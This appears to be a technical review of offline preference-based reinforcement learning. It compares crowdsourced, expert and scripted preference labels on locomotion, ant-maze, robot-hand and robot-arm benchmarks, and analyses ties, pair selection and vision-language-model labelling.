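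A similar difficulty arises because the transformer can give the same state and action different rewards depending on what came before, while the learner receives only the current state. When Kim and colleagues gave the learner some history, the predicted reward of the previous step, the average score fell from 83.7 to 76.9 in locomotion and from 49.4 to 37.8 in the ant mazes. They suspect this is because IQL's settings were tuned for learning without history.

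### Average scores for each learner

The table gives the average normalized scores that Yuan and colleagues report for nine locomotion datasets, six ant mazes and nine robot-hand datasets, with three runs per dataset.

| Tasks | Learner | Oracle | ST, small network | CS, small network | ST, transformer | CS, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 73.3 | 69.9 | 69.1 |
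| Locomotion | CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 50.1 | 52.1 | 55.6 |
| Locomotion | TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 51.9 | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| Ant mazes | IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 57.7 | 56.1 |
| Ant mazes | CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 45.6 | 50.1 |
| Ant mazes | TD3BC | 19.3 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 21.6 | 25.4 |
| Robot hand | IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| Robot hand | CQL | 2.1 | 42.4 | 40.2 | 41.6 | 42.2 |
| Robot hand | TD3BC | 14.2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 5.4 | 5.6 |

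With IQL, which Yuan and colleagues found the most consistent of the three learners, scripted labels have the higher average in all six comparisons. The gaps are small, at most about four points. These results fit their description of crowd labels as competitive, but don't suggest that crowd labels are better than scripted ones.

The largest gap between crowd and scripted labels is in locomotion with TD3BC. Crowd labels score 23 points lower than scripted ones with the small network but 8 points higher with the transformer. Switching from the small network to the transformer raised the crowd average by 20 points and lowered the scripted average by 11. This would make sense if the transformer suited human judgment and the small network's plain sum suited the script, but with IQL the same switch lowered both averages by about four points.

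Across the whole table, the transformer did better than the small network in eight of nine averages with crowd labels (the exception is locomotion with IQL) and in four of nine with scripted labels. This is moderate evidence for the transformer design.

The two reward models also differ in ways unrelated to human judgment. For example, the small network is an average of three separately trained copies, while the transformer is a single model. Keeping the transformer but fixing all its weights at 1/H would show whether the weighting matters.

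### Counting the locomotion datasets

Averages can hide a single extreme score, so it helps to count. Nine locomotion datasets and three learners make 27 comparisons for each reward model. The crowd mean is higher in the following number:

| Learner | Small network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| CQL | 1 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| TD3BC | 0 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Total | 3 of 27 | 15 of 27 |

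The 27 comparisons are not independent, because the three learners use the same labels. Counting each dataset as one case avoids most of this problem. With the small network, scripted labels did better with at least two of the three learners in all nine datasets. If the two kinds of label were equally good, the same kind would do better in all nine only about 0.4% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that scripted labels work better with the small network, at least as measured by the task reward, which the script also used to make its labels.

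With the transformer, crowd labels won a majority of learners in four datasets and scripted labels in five, so the count favours neither.

Crowd labels had their best result on hopper-medium with the transformer, where they beat scripted labels with all three learners. IQL scored 67.8 with crowd labels against 37.5 with scripted ones, CQL 63.5 against 44.0, and TD3BC 99.4 against 62.9. TD3BC's 99.4 is also far above the 60.4 it reached on the task reward. An advantage here makes sense, because the workers' criteria put a steady hop ahead of distance, and a hopper that stays up can keep collecting reward. But the small network scored slightly worse with the same 2,000 crowd labels than with scripted ones, so if the workers did contribute something useful, only the transformer could extract it.

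### HalfCheetah, where the crowd clearly does worse

With IQL, crowd labels have a lower mean score than scripted labels on all three halfcheetah datasets, whichever reward model is used. The clearest case is halfcheetah-medium with the small network, where scripted labels score 47.0 ± 0.1 and crowd labels 43.3 ± 0.2. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.0001, which would remain significant after correcting for all 54 locomotion comparisons. With the transformer, the scores are 45.1 ± 0.2 for scripted labels and 43.2 ± 0.3 for crowd labels.

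The robot's task is to cover as much distance as possible in a fixed time. A script can measure this exactly, while a worker has to judge it by eye from two four-second clips. The medium recordings all come from one policy, so many pairs look nearly the same. The workers also had to prefer a robot that ran normally over one that was unstable, which may reduce speed and does not add to the score. Human judgment therefore has little to add in this task and many chances to introduce errors, although a loss of 3.7 points is small compared with the swings in the hopper tasks.

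### One dataset that can reverse the averages

Scores for hopper-medium-replay, the recordings of a hopper that was still learning, vary more than those of any other locomotion dataset:

| Learner | Oracle | ST, small network | CS, small network | ST, transformer | CS, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 97.4 ± 6.4 | 70.1 ± 14.3 | 87.1 ± 6.1 | 64.4 ± 21.5 | 22.7 ± 0.8 |
| CQL | 95.1 ± 5.3 | 2.1 ± 0.4 | 1.8 ± 0.0 | 2.1 ± 0.5 | 53.0 ± 13.0 |
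| TD3BC | 64.4 ± 21.5 | 44.4 ± 18.9 | 25.8 ± 12.3 | 24.4 ± 7.4 | 41.4 ± 20.9 |

With IQL, the same crowd labels lead to a score of 87 with one reward model and 23 with the other. With CQL, the ranking of the two reward models reverses. The three IQL runs that averaged 22.7 were almost identical, so the low score was probably caused by a flaw in the learned reward rather than bad luck in training the policy.

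The IQL locomotion averages also depend heavily on hopper-medium-replay. With the small network, scripted labels average 73.7 and crowd labels 73.3, but scripted labels lead by 2.7 points if that dataset is left out. With the transformer, leaving it out turns a small scripted lead into a crowd lead of 3.6 points. A difference of a few points between these averages is therefore weak evidence that either kind of label is better.

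Yuan and colleagues cite the score of 1.8 as an example of CQL's occasional collapse. In the table, CQL collapses in the same way with scripted labels under both reward models, so the crowdsourced labels were not the cause.

One possible cause is that preference labels don't fix the zero point of the learned reward. If the reward is negative at most steps, the hopper can limit its losses by falling at once, because a fall ends the episode, and its score is then close to zero. The early attempts in the medium-replay recordings would give a learner many falls to copy. CQL also collapsed with two of the four label and reward-model combinations in walker2d-medium-replay, where a fall ends the episode too. It never collapsed in the halfcheetah tasks, which run for a fixed time.

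IQL's result counts against this explanation. With the same crowd labels and small network, IQL reached 87.1 and CQL reached 1.8, but a negative reward should have misled IQL as well. The explanation can hold only if the two learners used separately fitted reward models or if the way IQL copies actions gave it some protection. Adding a constant to the learned reward and rerunning CQL would be a quick test.

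### Repeated entries in the results

Some scores in the tables by Yuan and colleagues also appear to be copied from one place to another. All three walker2d results for TD3BC on the task reward match the IQL results to the last decimal, including the standard deviations, which is unlikely to happen by chance with two different algorithms. The printed TD3BC scores average 76.05, but the stated average is 76.45, so Yuan and colleagues may have calculated the average from the correct numbers before making the mistake.

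In hopper-medium-replay, TD3BC's task-reward score of 64.42 ± 21.52 is identical to IQL's score with scripted labels and the transformer. If the stated IQL average of 69.9 and the other eight entries are correct, the IQL score should be about 59. An error in either entry would not change the counts of crowd wins, because the counts don't use the task-reward column and the crowd score of 22.7 is lower than both 64.42 and 59.

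An additional experiment on choosing pairs for labelling has the same problem. With 100 new crowd labels per method, IQL and the small network scored 42.8 in hopper-medium-replay with random pairs and 63.3 with pairs on which the three copies of the network disagreed. That 20-point gain is larger than most of the gaps between crowd and scripted labels. The experiment also covered an ant maze, but two of the three scores given for it exactly match entries in the main tables. One of those entries is for CQL, a learner that this experiment did not use, so only the hopper result seems safe to use.

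### Ant mazes

On the ant mazes, IQL averaged 58.9 with scripted labels and 55.9 with crowd labels when the reward model was the small network. With the task reward itself, it averaged 57.2. Human labels should have an advantage in these mazes, because a worker can see which ant is making progress when the script labels the pair a tie.

With CQL and the small network, the crowd's advantage appears in some mazes and is reversed in others:

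| Maze | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 93.7 ± 2.0 | 64.0 ± 10.1 |
| U-shaped, diverse | 34.1 ± 28.1 | 6.8 ± 4.1 |
| Medium, play | 8.0 ± 13.1 | 60.3 ± 9.6 |
| Medium, diverse | 17.5 ± 6.5 | 47.0 ± 11.9 |
| Large, play | 1.7 ± 1.5 | 44.5 ± 14.0 |
| Large, diverse | 20.9 ± 8.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

In "diverse" recordings the ant heads for random targets from random starting points, and in "play" recordings it heads for hand-picked places. A clip from a small maze is more likely to show the ant at the target, so the script should produce fewer ties there. This would explain the first five rows but not the last.

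IQL scored 74.2 in the medium play maze with the same scripted labels that gave CQL 8.0, so CQL's failure can't be due only to a lack of information in those labels. Either the labels contained enough information to train a good policy, or IQL needs very little information from the reward in this maze, as Shin and colleagues found for many offline datasets. TD3BC learned almost nothing in the four larger mazes with any reward, including the task reward, so its average depends entirely on the two small ones.

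### Robot hands

In the robot-hand tasks, a simulated hand with 24 joints turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Most of the scores are uninformative. In hammering, all policies trained on the human and cloned recordings scored below 2, whatever the reward or learner, which is too low to tell whether better labels help.

The averages therefore depend mostly on the pen tasks and the three sets of expert recordings, for which the source of the crowd labels is unclear. With IQL and the small network, scripted labels average 53.5 and crowd labels 49.3. A single policy in hammer-expert seems to account for the gap. The crowd score on that task is 91.2 ± 62.3, which fits two runs at about 127 and one at about 19. If the third run had also reached 127, the crowd average would have been 53.3.

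CQL's results are also odd. It averages 2.1 when trained on the task reward, but at least 40 with each of the four combinations of labels and reward model. Almost all of the difference comes from the expert recordings, where CQL scores near zero with the task reward and above 100 with scripted labels. As in Pong, scripted labels also produce the gain, so human insight can't explain it. The learned reward must have suited CQL better for some other reason, perhaps its scale.

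### Expert human labels

Kim and colleagues compared their own labels with scripted ones on the same pairs, using IQL and eight runs per dataset. They also tested a third reward model, an LSTM. This older type of network scores a step from its history, as the transformer does, but weights all steps equally. The table shows average normalized scores, or success rates for the robot arm.

| Tasks | Reward model | Scripted labels | Expert human labels |
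|---|---|---|---|
| Ant mazes | Small network | 26.3 | 20.2 |
| Ant mazes | LSTM | 39.0 | 24.3 |
| Ant mazes | Transformer | 50.0 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | Small network | 79.6 | 62.4 |
| Locomotion | LSTM | 85.6 | 71.0 |
| Locomotion | Transformer | 80.1 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Small network | 77.3 | 72.8 |
| Robot arm | LSTM | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Robot arm | Transformer | 77.6 | 74.7 |

In all three kinds of task, the small network and the LSTM did worse with human labels than with scripted ones, while the transformer did about equally well with both. This supports the view that human labels require a suitable model, and the LSTM results suggest that history alone isn't enough. The results don't prove that the weights make the difference, since a transformer may just be easier to train on a few hundred comparisons.

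The averages for the ant mazes hide two large differences in opposite directions. With the transformer, human labels scored 42.4 and scripted labels 23.1 in the large play maze, but in the large diverse maze human labels scored 19.6 and scripted labels 44.5. Both gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. The mazes have the same layout and each had 1,000 labelled pairs, so there is no obvious reason for human labels to help in one and hurt in the other. Each maze had only one set of labels, and another set might have given different results.

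Kim and colleagues also compared the trained ants without using the task reward. They watched pairs of ants trained with different reward models, without knowing which was which, and preferred those trained with the transformer to those trained with the other two. All of these ants had learned from human labels, so the test doesn't show whether people would prefer the results of human labels to those of scripted ones. The researchers who judged the ants had also supplied the labels.

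### The same datasets in two studies

The two studies share four locomotion datasets: the medium-replay and medium-expert recordings of the hopper and the walker. The studies' average IQL scores on these four can be compared directly.

| Study | Oracle | ST, small network | Human, small network | ST, transformer | Human, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (experts) | 84.4 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 80.1 | 83.7 |
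| Yuan and colleagues (crowd) | 99.7 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 85.8 | 74.9 |

With the small network, expert labels did much worse than scripted ones, and crowd labels did about as well. With the transformer, expert labels did slightly better than scripted ones, and crowd labels did much worse. The hopper-medium-replay dataset accounts for three quarters of the expert labels' deficit with the small network and nearly all of the crowd labels' deficit with the transformer.

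These results don't show that experts and crowds need different reward models, because the second study also had far more labels, used clips twice as long, and averaged three copies of the small network. The rest of the set-up matters too. In the task-reward column, which involves no labels, the averages differ by 15 points even though both studies used IQL on the same recordings.

The small network's mean score of 11.6 with expert labels in hopper-medium-replay looks especially unrepresentative of its eight runs. That mean and the standard deviation of 30.3 would fit seven runs near zero and one near 87. If so, the network usually failed outright but once matched the transformer's 84.5.

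Later work suggests that a simple network can learn much more from the same labels. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network with two layers of 256 units on ten labels per dataset, then ran IQL. On hopper-medium-replay, using ten of the expert human labels that Kim and colleagues had released, this network averaged 36.5, three times the score the earlier network reached with 500. Luu and colleagues estimate that in the D4RL tasks it needs about 50 to 100 labels to match training on the task reward. The poor results from 2023 therefore reflect that particular small network more than the method of scoring each step alone.

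Luu and colleagues chose human labels for this dataset because scripted ones were "ineffective across baselines even when provided in large quantities". The other studies don't support this. Kim and colleagues' transformer scored 94.2 with scripted labels, the highest score either of the two earlier studies obtained on this dataset with any labels. Luu and colleagues also report 91.3 for a network given scripted labels on thousands of additional pairs, unless they made an exception and used human labels there too. Human labels were probably better in their set-up, but this can't be a general property of the dataset.

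Their main comparison shows how much the training method can matter when the number of labels is fixed. With ten labels per dataset, these methods averaged the following scores on the four shared datasets, where IQL trained on the task reward averaged 93.6:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Contrastive Preference Learning (no reward model) | 26.8 |
| Inverse Preference Learning (no reward model) | 46.4 |
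| The direct method of An and colleagues (no reward model) | 58.7 |
| Simple reward network | 65.3 |
| VOTP, the method of Luu and colleagues | 92.8 |

VOTP also labels more pairs based on their similarity to the ten labelled ones, so it learns from more data than the simple network. Three of the four datasets used scripted labels, so the table compares methods rather than labellers. Still, its scores span 66 points, far more than the gap between human and scripted labels in most of the experiments above.

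The method also affects how much harm wrong labels do. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) added errors to human-labelled comparisons at rates of 10%, 20% and 40%. Its reward model, SARA, puts the preferred clips in one group and the rejected clips in another, ignoring which clips were paired. It learns a numerical summary of each group and rewards a step according to how closely the behaviour so far resembles the preferred group. SARA's scores stayed stable up to an error rate of 20%, while some competing methods lost as much as 73% on individual datasets. At 40%, every method got worse.

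Breaking up the pairs can put a mediocre clip in the preferred group because it beat a terrible one, and a good clip in the rejected group because it lost to an excellent one. Rajaram and colleagues nevertheless found that SARA significantly outperformed each competing method across 24 combinations of task and error rate. If crowd labels contain more mistakes than scripted ones, some of their deficit with the small network could come from how that network handles mistakes. Training SARA on both sets of *Uni-RLHF* labels would test this directly.

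## Why human labels help early and fall behind later

*Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) compared crowd and scripted labels over ten rounds of an online study. Crowd labels did better after the first round, but scripted labels did better after the last. An online study can show when human judgment is most useful because labellers see new clips as the agent improves. A fixed dataset can't show this because it gives only one score per set of labels.

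### Ten rounds of labels for a simulated walker

Metcalf and colleagues trained separate agents to make a simulated two-legged robot stand, walk and run. Each agent first spent 10,000 steps moving at random and exploring, with no information about its task. Ten rounds of labelling followed, 20,000 steps apart. After the last round, at step 190,000, the reward model received no more labels, but the agent kept training until step 500,000.

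In each round, fifty crowd participants judged each of 200 pairs of clips. They read a description of the task and answered "first", "second", "equal" or "cannot tell". The most common answer became the label, and the researchers dropped pairs labelled "cannot tell". Overall, 2,033 participants gave about 280,000 answers. The reward model learned from 100 pairs per round. The script returned a tie only if both clips had exactly the same total task reward.

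Each score below is an agent's return divided by the return of an agent trained on the task reward for the same number of steps, so a score of 1 means the two returns are equal. The scores are averages over ten runs.

| Stage of training | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first round | Crowd | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| After the first round | Scripted | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
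| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Crowd | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Steps 0 to 190,000 | Scripted | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Crowd | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Scripted | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The 1.01 for running doesn't mean that the robot could run, since the agent it kept pace with had barely started training.

The late advantage of scripted labels is well supported. Even in running, where the gap is smallest, Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.002 if the published spreads are standard deviations between runs. The ten crowd runs aren't fully independent, though, because they drew different samples from the same set of labelled pairs.

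The early advantage of crowd labels is less certain. Metcalf and colleagues do not report the spread of the first-round scores, and over the first 190,000 steps as a whole, results with the two kinds of label differ by at most 0.02. The crowd labels' lead either disappeared quickly or was partly luck.

### Ties between two poor clips

In the first round, the crowd and the script labeled the same pairs of clips, so the choice of pairs can't explain the difference in results. The clips came from an agent that had learned nothing about its task, and most of its movements looked random. The crowd called some pairs equal and had only a weak preference in most, while the script never labeled a pair as a tie. Metcalf and colleagues think this difference explains why the crowd's labels did better.

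Suppose two flailing robots earn 20.1 and 20.0 points. The script labels the first as better, just as it would if the second had earned nothing. The loss for that label keeps falling as the two sums of learned rewards move further apart. With only 100 labels, the network may separate the sums using an accidental difference, such as the angle of a knee. A tie label instead pulls the sums together, so the network learns to value both kinds of flailing about equally.

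The script's choice is still correct by its own measure, and over thousands of labels, small differences can add up to useful information. So if ties explain the crowd's lead, that lead should shrink as labels accumulate, which is consistent with the table.

The crowd's first-round labels matched the script's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. Every tie counts as a mismatch. If the crowd had called 20% of pairs equal, for example, a 58% match rate would mean it agreed with the script on 73% of the pairs where it chose a clip.

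The crowd's lead was largest in walking, where its labels matched the script's most often, and smallest in running, where they matched least. If the crowd did better by overruling the script's choices, its lead should have been larger where the labels differed more. Ties are a more plausible explanation because their share was similar in all three tasks. The extra disagreements in running may have been mistakes that offset some of the benefit, although three tasks are too few to tell.

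Metcalf and colleagues did not test a script that returns a tie when two totals are close, as one of the *B-Pref* teachers does. If that script's labels worked as well as the crowd's in the first round, the crowd's advantage would come from calling ties, which is easy to program.

### How strong is a preference?

Offering workers an "equal" button doesn't fully solve the problem, because the standard Bradley–Terry model has no separate probability for a tie. *Multi-Type Preference Learning* (2024) describes this as a significant limitation. *Uni-RLHF* counts a tie as half a choice for each clip. On average, training on a tie this way has the same effect as labeling the pair by coin flip, but without the randomness.

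When people who see no difference between two clips choose at random, their answers distort the measured strength of a preference. Suppose that, over many similar pairs, people prefer clip A 50% of the time and clip B 20% of the time, and see no difference in the remaining 30%. Among the clear answers, A wins by 2.5 to 1. Random choices in the other cases raise A's total to 65% and B's to 35%, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. A standard model fitted to these answers underestimates how much better A is. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) makes this argument for language models and proposes a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a separate probability for ties.

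Labels can also record the strength of a preference directly. Yuan and colleagues note that their format allows (0.75, 0.25) for a slight preference, with no change to the loss. The loss for that label is lowest when the model predicts a 75% preference, where the learned reward sums differ by ln 3, or about 1.1. With a label of (1, 0), the loss keeps falling as the difference grows.

Metcalf and colleagues had fifty votes per pair but labeled each pair by majority vote, so a 26 to 24 split produced the same label as a 50 to 0 split. Retraining on the vote shares as graded labels would test whether the lost detail matters, without collecting more votes.

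### Workers agreed more as their policies fell behind

Metcalf and colleagues propose that in the later rounds both clips in a pair came close to the target behaviour, so people could no longer tell which was better. The walking task fits this explanation, because the crowd matched the script less often in the last two rounds. The standing task fits it poorly, because the match rate rose slightly towards the end even though this task has the largest late gap, 0.35.

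Agreement among the workers also rose. Metcalf and colleagues measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $\bar P$ is the probability that two randomly chosen workers give the same answer to the same pair, and $P_e$ is the probability that they would agree by chance, given how often the crowd uses each answer. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

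Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. If the overall shares of the four answers were 40%, 40%, 15% and 5% throughout, chance agreement ($P_e$) would be about 0.35, and two workers would have given the same answer on about 41% of pairs at the start and 64% at the end.

People agreed more as their labels became less useful. This can happen because kappa measures consistency, and people can be consistent while all missing the same thing. If everyone judges standing by whether the robot is upright, they will agree on most pairs but provide no information about the last few centimetres of height. The task reward, which determines the score, may count those centimetres.

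Timing may also matter, because the scores diverged after labelling had stopped, when the agents still had 310,000 steps left. Metcalf and colleagues suspect that the reward learned from the crowd generalised less well to good behaviour that nobody had labelled. If so, the last labels may have been fine, and more rounds of labelling might have corrected the reward. An offline reward model never gets such corrections, but the problem may be smaller offline because the policy stays closer to recorded behaviour.

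Metcalf and colleagues also tried training an agent on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest worker agreement, and compared it with agents trained on 100 random pairs and on the 100 pairs with the lowest agreement.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

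Pairs with low agreement gave the worst results, as expected, but pairs with high agreement did worse than randomly chosen pairs in two of the three tasks. The pairs that nearly everyone agrees on probably contain the most obvious differences, so a hundred of them may provide largely the same information.

### Differences too small to see

Other experiments test more directly whether people can tell similar clips apart. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) showed people pairs of clips whose task rewards differed by varying amounts. The smaller the difference, the less often people chose the clip with the higher reward, even when the instruction was simply to run as fast as possible.

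In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test and let people skip unclear pairs. The tasks were turning a dial, hammering a nail and walking. As the gap grew, people answered more pairs, and their answers matched the task reward more often. The labellers were the researchers themselves, so unfamiliarity with the tasks can't explain the errors.

People have trouble with close pairs, but it is less clear how much this harms the policy. A guessed label contains no information, so it wastes part of the budget. Wrong guesses can also do damage, as *B-Pref* showed with a teacher that erred mostly on close pairs.

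### A prediction for fixed datasets

The recordings in a fixed dataset can resemble an early or a late stage of training, even though the dataset has no rounds. Medium-replay data includes some pairs of two poor clips and others whose clips differ a great deal, while in medium data the two clips in many pairs look alike. If the online pattern carries over, crowd labels should compare better with scripted labels on medium-replay data than on medium data.

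As a rough check, the table uses the locomotion scores published by Yuan and colleagues. It shows the IQL score with crowd labels minus the IQL score with scripted labels, averaged over the three robots.

| Recordings | Small network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay | +3.6 | −15.6 |
| Medium | 0.0 | +10.8 |
| Medium-expert | −5.0 | +0.5 |

The results with the small network fit the prediction, but those with the transformer contradict it. Both depend heavily on the hopper. Without it, crowd labels do worst against scripted labels on medium-replay with either reward model, trailing by about 3 points. With the hopper included, crowd labels do relatively better on medium-replay in four of the six combinations of learner and reward model, which could easily happen by chance.

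Crowd labels did clearly worse than scripted ones on halfcheetah-medium, which fits the idea that people struggle with similar clips. But the walker2d-medium recordings also come from a single policy, and IQL scored 4 to 5 points higher there with crowd labels than with scripted ones.

The pattern therefore remains a prediction for offline learning. A better test would use the existing crowd labels and sort the 2,000 labelled pairs in each dataset by their gap in task reward. Researchers could then measure how often the crowd and scripted labels agreed at each gap size, and train separate reward models on the pairs with small gaps and those with large gaps.

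### Choosing pairs that people can judge

Researchers could also avoid wasting labels by choosing pairs more carefully. In the small test, Yuan and colleagues trained the three reward networks on 20 random pairs, added 40 pairs on which the networks disagreed strongly, retrained, and added another 40. Choosing pairs this way raised IQL's score on hopper-medium-replay from 42.8 to 63.3 (p ≈ 0.03, with three runs each).

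A third method picked the pairs whose predicted preference was most uncertain, as measured by entropy, and scored only 44.5 ± 6.8. This may be because entropy is high whenever the prediction is close to 50%, even when all three networks correctly agree that two clips are equally good and disagreement is therefore zero.

But selecting by disagreement can also favour close pairs, as *S-EPOA* shows under simplifying assumptions. Suppose one network underestimates the gap between two clips by 1 and another overestimates it by 1. If the true gap is 0, they predict preferences of 27% and 73%. If the true gap is 4, they predict 95% and 99%. The errors are the same size, but the networks disagree much more about the close pair, which is harder for a person to judge.

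The proof assumes that the networks' estimates are equally noisy for every clip. In practice the networks may disagree most on unfamiliar behaviour, which could be why selecting pairs by disagreement worked on hopper-medium-replay. Metcalf and colleagues also selected their pairs this way, which may have made their later rounds harder than the agent's progress alone would have.

*CLARIFY* tries to select pairs that are both informative and easy to tell apart. It represents each clip as a point in a learned space and uses earlier answers to arrange the points:

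1. Clips that a labeller could tell apart move away from each other, and clips from skipped pairs move together.
2. Preferred clips move towards other preferred clips, and rejected clips towards other rejected ones.
3. The method then favours new pairs at distances where clear answers have been common, and picks those with the highest disagreement among them.

In tests, the scripted teacher skipped any pair of clips whose total rewards differed by less than half the average clip's total. On four tasks, it could answer 47% to 76% of the pairs that CLARIFY selected, but only 13% to 32% of those selected by disagreement alone.

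But clarity alone isn't enough. A variant that always picked pairs from the distances with the clearest answers succeeded on 61% of dial-turning attempts, compared with 78% for the full method. Mu and colleagues think the variant's pairs were too similar to one another, which may also be why the high-agreement pairs in the walker study did poorly.

Another experiment compared CLARIFY with disagreement-based selection using real human labels for the walking task. Each method had three runs of 100 pairs each.

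| Measure | CLARIFY | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs answered | 63% | 53% |
| Answers matching the task reward | 87% | 67% |
| Policy's return | 421 ± 52 | 266 ± 34 |

Out of 100 pairs, CLARIFY therefore yielded about 55 matching labels and 8 contrary ones, while disagreement yielded about 36 and 18. The difference in return is larger than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.02), but both policies scored far below the 830 that IQL reached with the task reward. The researchers again labelled the pairs themselves, so the test doesn't show how much CLARIFY would help a paid crowd.

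A newer method questions whether the reward is the right thing to be uncertain about. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that reward networks may disagree about behaviour that a good policy would never use, so labels there are wasted. They train a value function for each learned reward and select the pair of recordings that maximises

$$\left|\left(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\right)\right|$$

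where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the value functions and $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the recordings. If one function values the recordings at 10 and 4 and the other at 5 and 9, the result is 10, and a single answer could settle which function is closer to the truth. If they differ by the same amount on both recordings, the result is zero, because a comparison could not tell them apart.

Yang and colleagues report strong results on robot-arm tasks with as few as ten comparisons. Their criterion doesn't account for whether a person could see the difference between the two options, so a natural next step for human labels would be to combine it with a measure of clarity.

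### Training with the errors that remain

Even well-chosen pairs will produce some wrong labels, but the training method can limit the damage, for example by giving the labels less to determine. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) first use unlabelled recordings to train a policy that can pursue many goals, each described by a list of numbers. They then use the labels to find the list, typically a few hundred numbers long, that best fits people's choices. A second stage also adjusts the policy. They report that the method is robust to noisy labels.

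SARA, the method that groups preferred and rejected clips, also tolerates a moderate number of errors. Rajaram and colleagues found that its learned rewards correlated more closely with the task reward than those of competing methods at each error rate they tested.

These methods work best when errors are scattered, because the correct labels can then outweigh them. They would help less with the late rounds of the walker study if the workers consistently overlooked the same small differences. The labels would then contain no information about those differences, and the researchers would need clearer instructions, a better view of the robot or a script that can measure what people can't see.

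## Machine labels that do not use the task reward

All the scripted labels discussed so far came from a reward function that someone had to write. Newer methods produce labels without one. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and returns text, can compare two clips using only a written description of the task. Other methods extend a small set of existing labels to thousands of new pairs. Researchers still mostly check these labels against the task reward, so there is more evidence about how well they replace scripted labels than about how well they replace human ones.

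### Asking a vision-language model

Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, used Google's Gemini to label recordings of a simulated robot arm. Their method, PLARE, works as follows:

1. It draws two segments at random and takes the first, middle and last frame of each.
2. It gives Gemini both sets of frames with a short task description, and asks for a description of each sequence and a comparison.
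3. It passes that answer back to Gemini and asks for a final label, which can be the first clip, the second clip or a tie.
4. After 10,000 such comparisons, it discards the ties and trains a policy on the rest.

The labelling took about ten hours, or 3.6 seconds per pair. A person still has to write the criterion. For one task it was "to open the safe door as large as possible", which serves the same purpose as the instructions for crowd workers in *Uni-RLHF* but is much shorter.

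PLARE trains the policy with Contrastive Preference Learning, which has no reward model. This method builds on the regret model, in which people's choices reflect how good each action was. A good policy gives good actions a high probability, so the policy's own log-probabilities can take the place of rewards. If the label favours $\sigma^1$ over $\sigma^0$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp S(\sigma^1)}{\exp S(\sigma^1) + \exp\left(\lambda S(\sigma^0)\right)}, \qquad S(\sigma) = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

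where $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability (or probability density) that the policy gives to the recorded action, and α and λ are settings. Training makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips. If λ is below 1, raising both sums equally also lowers the loss, which keeps the policy close to the recordings.

### Results on four robot-arm tasks

The tasks come from MetaWorld, a benchmark of simulated manipulation. Its recordings contain 2,500 attempts, about half of them successful. The table shows how often Gemini's labels matched the ground-truth labels, then success rates in percent, averaged over four runs. "Reward model" means training a reward network on the same Gemini labels, then training the policy with IQL.

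| Task | Gemini label accuracy | Imitation only | Gemini, reward model | Gemini, PLARE | Ground-truth labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70% | 61.5 | 67.4 | 84.9 | 87.0 |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 69% | 49.3 | 65.1 | 65.5 | 84.0 |
| Slide a plate | 81% | 39.1 | 49.0 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| Open a door | 70% | 57.5 | 65.2 | 70.9 | 85.0 |
| Average | 73% | 51.9 | 61.7 | 70.0 | 78.3 |

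PLARE beat imitation in every task, so Gemini's labels helped. On average, replacing Gemini's labels with ground-truth labels added about eight points. Replacing the reward model with PLARE added about the same, so the training method mattered as much as the labels here.

Label accuracy alone doesn't explain the results. Gemini got about 30% of the labels wrong in three tasks, but these errors lowered the score by 2 points in the drawer task, 14 in the door task and 19 in the sweeping task. Perhaps the errors in the drawer task fell on less important pairs, or perhaps the policy for that task needs less guidance. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

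Discarding ties raised the mean score in all four tasks, by 1 to 5 points. This seems to conflict with the walker study, where ties were probably the crowd's main advantage, but Gemini may have called pairs equal only because three small frames didn't show the difference. It called 36% of the plate-sliding pairs equal, far more than in the other tasks, and discarding ties helped most there.

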